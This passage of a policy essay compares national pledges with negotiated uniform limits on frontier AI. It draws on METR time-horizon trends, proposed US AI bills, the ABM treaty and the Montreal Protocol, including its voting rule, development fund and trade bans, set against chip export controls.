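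A promise about what a model can do would be much harder to check. METR, for example, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the result by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 20 hours could then have a true horizon of about 9 hours or 46. If a government had promised to allow no model above 20 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether it had kept its promise. Self-set capability pledges, where each country also chose its own test, would be even harder to compare.

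### Seventeen doublings between pledges

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons, which measure task length by how long people take, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued for the five years between rounds of Paris pledges, time horizons would double nearly 17 times, growing by a factor of about 100,000. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, so they would then reach tasks that take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work.

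The trend could slow, so this is not a forecast, and a longer time horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. But the case against five-year rounds doesn't depend on the exact rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so horizons would still double at least 15 times between pledges. At METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, they would grow almost 400-fold. Even with annual rounds, horizons would grow tenfold between pledges at the current rate.

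Agreeing on principles first and limits later is also slow, which counts against doing it for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some researchers want a framework convention for AI, like the UN climate convention, to which governments would add more specific agreements over time. Under the climate convention, the first binding targets took 13 years to enter into force. Finke compares AI with the ozone layer, which thinned slowly and fairly steadily, so governments had time to begin in 1985 with a convention that only committed them to research and cooperation. For AI, he would impose the restrictions at the start and postpone only the decision on when to lift them.

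A government can revise its own pledge faster than it can renegotiate a treaty, which is an advantage of pledges. But it can weaken the pledge just as quickly, as AI companies have done with their safety frameworks. A uniform limit could be revised as quickly as a pledge only if some body had the power to change it without a new treaty.

### Restraint between military rivals

A country that cuts its emissions may lose some economic growth, but the cut doesn't leave it exposed to attack. Palacio observes that the United States and China each believe that falling behind in AI would leave them militarily vulnerable. Limiting AI would also mean giving up larger benefits. Some people claim that AI could cure cancer, and *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody ever claimed this about fossil fuels.

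A government in this position is unlikely to pledge much unless its rival is bound at the same time and each can check the other's compliance. Arms control is the closer precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Finke considers similar to an AI limit, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defenses. Each gave up a possible military advantage over the other, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

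Rivals have occasionally restrained themselves without a treaty. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, with no inspections. But the Cold War was ending, and both had begun to see many of those weapons as a liability. Neither the US nor the Chinese government sees its best AI models as a liability. Security rivalry therefore strengthens the case for negotiated limits over separate pledges, but it also makes any limit less likely.

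### Limits without a known danger point

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners treated 1.5 °C as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay finds the same habit in arguments about when AI will reach human level.

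In laboratory games, players kept even unenforced promises when they knew exactly where catastrophe began. A known danger point would therefore be the best argument for relying on pledges, but AI has no known danger point. Pledges on AI need some other support, such as enforcement or a penalty for staying out of the agreement.

A uniform limit doesn't have to mark the point where danger begins. Drivers can obey a speed limit of 50 without believing that 51 is fatal. But supporters of a uniform limit should describe it as a precaution, because someone will probably cross it without disaster, as developers already have with the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

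### Promises backed by domestic law

American climate pledges have changed with each change of president, so other governments have reason to ask whether a law would back an American promise on AI. Congress has three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

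| Proposal | Who tests the models | What developers must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards before internal or external use |

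The SAFE AI Act matters most for an international limit because it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require developers to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building frontier models. If compute counts as one of those inputs, the United States could use this power to carry out an international ceiling on training runs.

A law of this kind could also let a president join an agreement without a Senate vote, as Obama did with Paris. Congress could pass a domestic limit first, and the president could then offer it to China in exchange for an equivalent one. American developers would object to moving first for the same reason senators objected to Kyoto, unless the law took full effect only when China acted too.

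The SAFE AI Act's timing is a problem because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, by which time there would have been five more doublings on METR's trend, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer, and President Trump, who opposes global AI rules, could veto it. Domestic law would make either a self-set pledge or a negotiated limit more credible, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

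### The Montreal Protocol as a model

Critics of the Paris approach often prefer the Montreal Protocol. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) presents it as a model for ending fossil fuel use and says governments have ignored its lessons. The protocol has had better results than Paris. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans, as UN News (2023) reported.

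The Montreal Protocol applied one schedule to all countries, with a simple allowance for developing ones. Developed countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years before following the schedule. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* emphasizes that both groups' commitments were binding and measurable. Because every country would eventually have to stop using CFCs, governments argued about dates and money instead of permanent shares.

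Two other provisions gave countries reasons to join. A fund paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, and developed and developing countries had an equal say in running it, according to IDOS's *World Ozone Day*. Members also banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost markets, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains.

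| Montreal provision | Closest counterpart for AI | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase-out of CFCs | A ban on the largest training runs | Governments may want to lift the ban later |
| Ten-year delay for poorer countries | Later deadlines for latecomers | One dangerous model could be enough to cause the harm |
| Fund for switching chemicals | Money or access to existing AI | No draft treaty promises an amount |
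| Faster schedule by two-thirds vote | A technical body that lowers the ceiling | The US and China could veto changes in the MIRI draft |
| No trade with non-members | No chip sales to non-members | The US already withholds its best chips from China |

The voting rule may be the most useful of these provisions for AI. Members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds everyone without new ratification. It normally takes effect six months after official notice. That delay would be slow for AI, since it spans nearly two of METR's doublings, but it is far shorter than the time needed to amend a treaty.

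The ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries would work poorly for AI. Ozone damage depended on total CFC emissions, so a poor country that used small amounts for another decade did little harm. If a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, no country able to train it could safely have extra time. An AI treaty would have to compensate latecomers with money or access to AI instead.

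AI also has no equivalent of the substitutes that made the ozone rules affordable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and arrangements for sharing the costs. Some chemical companies, including large American ones, were already patenting replacements and expected to profit from the rules, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. No AI company yet has a proven safer way to build very capable models, but a company that had one might lobby for strict limits for the same reason.

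Trade restrictions have a closer counterpart in AI. The Climate Leadership Council considers a complete ban on trade with non-members impractical for future climate agreements, but advanced chips are more like CFCs than fossil fuels because only a few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that had not passed an international agency's safety checks.

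This could be a strong incentive for a country such as India that has to import its chips. It would give the United States no reason to join, since American companies design most of them. The threat of losing access has little force against China, which is already under American controls, unless joining would end those controls, and ending them would shrink the American lead. Smuggling weakens the threat further. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

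Chips also last for years, whereas a country that relied on imported CFCs needed regular supplies to make new refrigerators and refill old ones. A government could therefore stock up on chips while it is a member and then leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.
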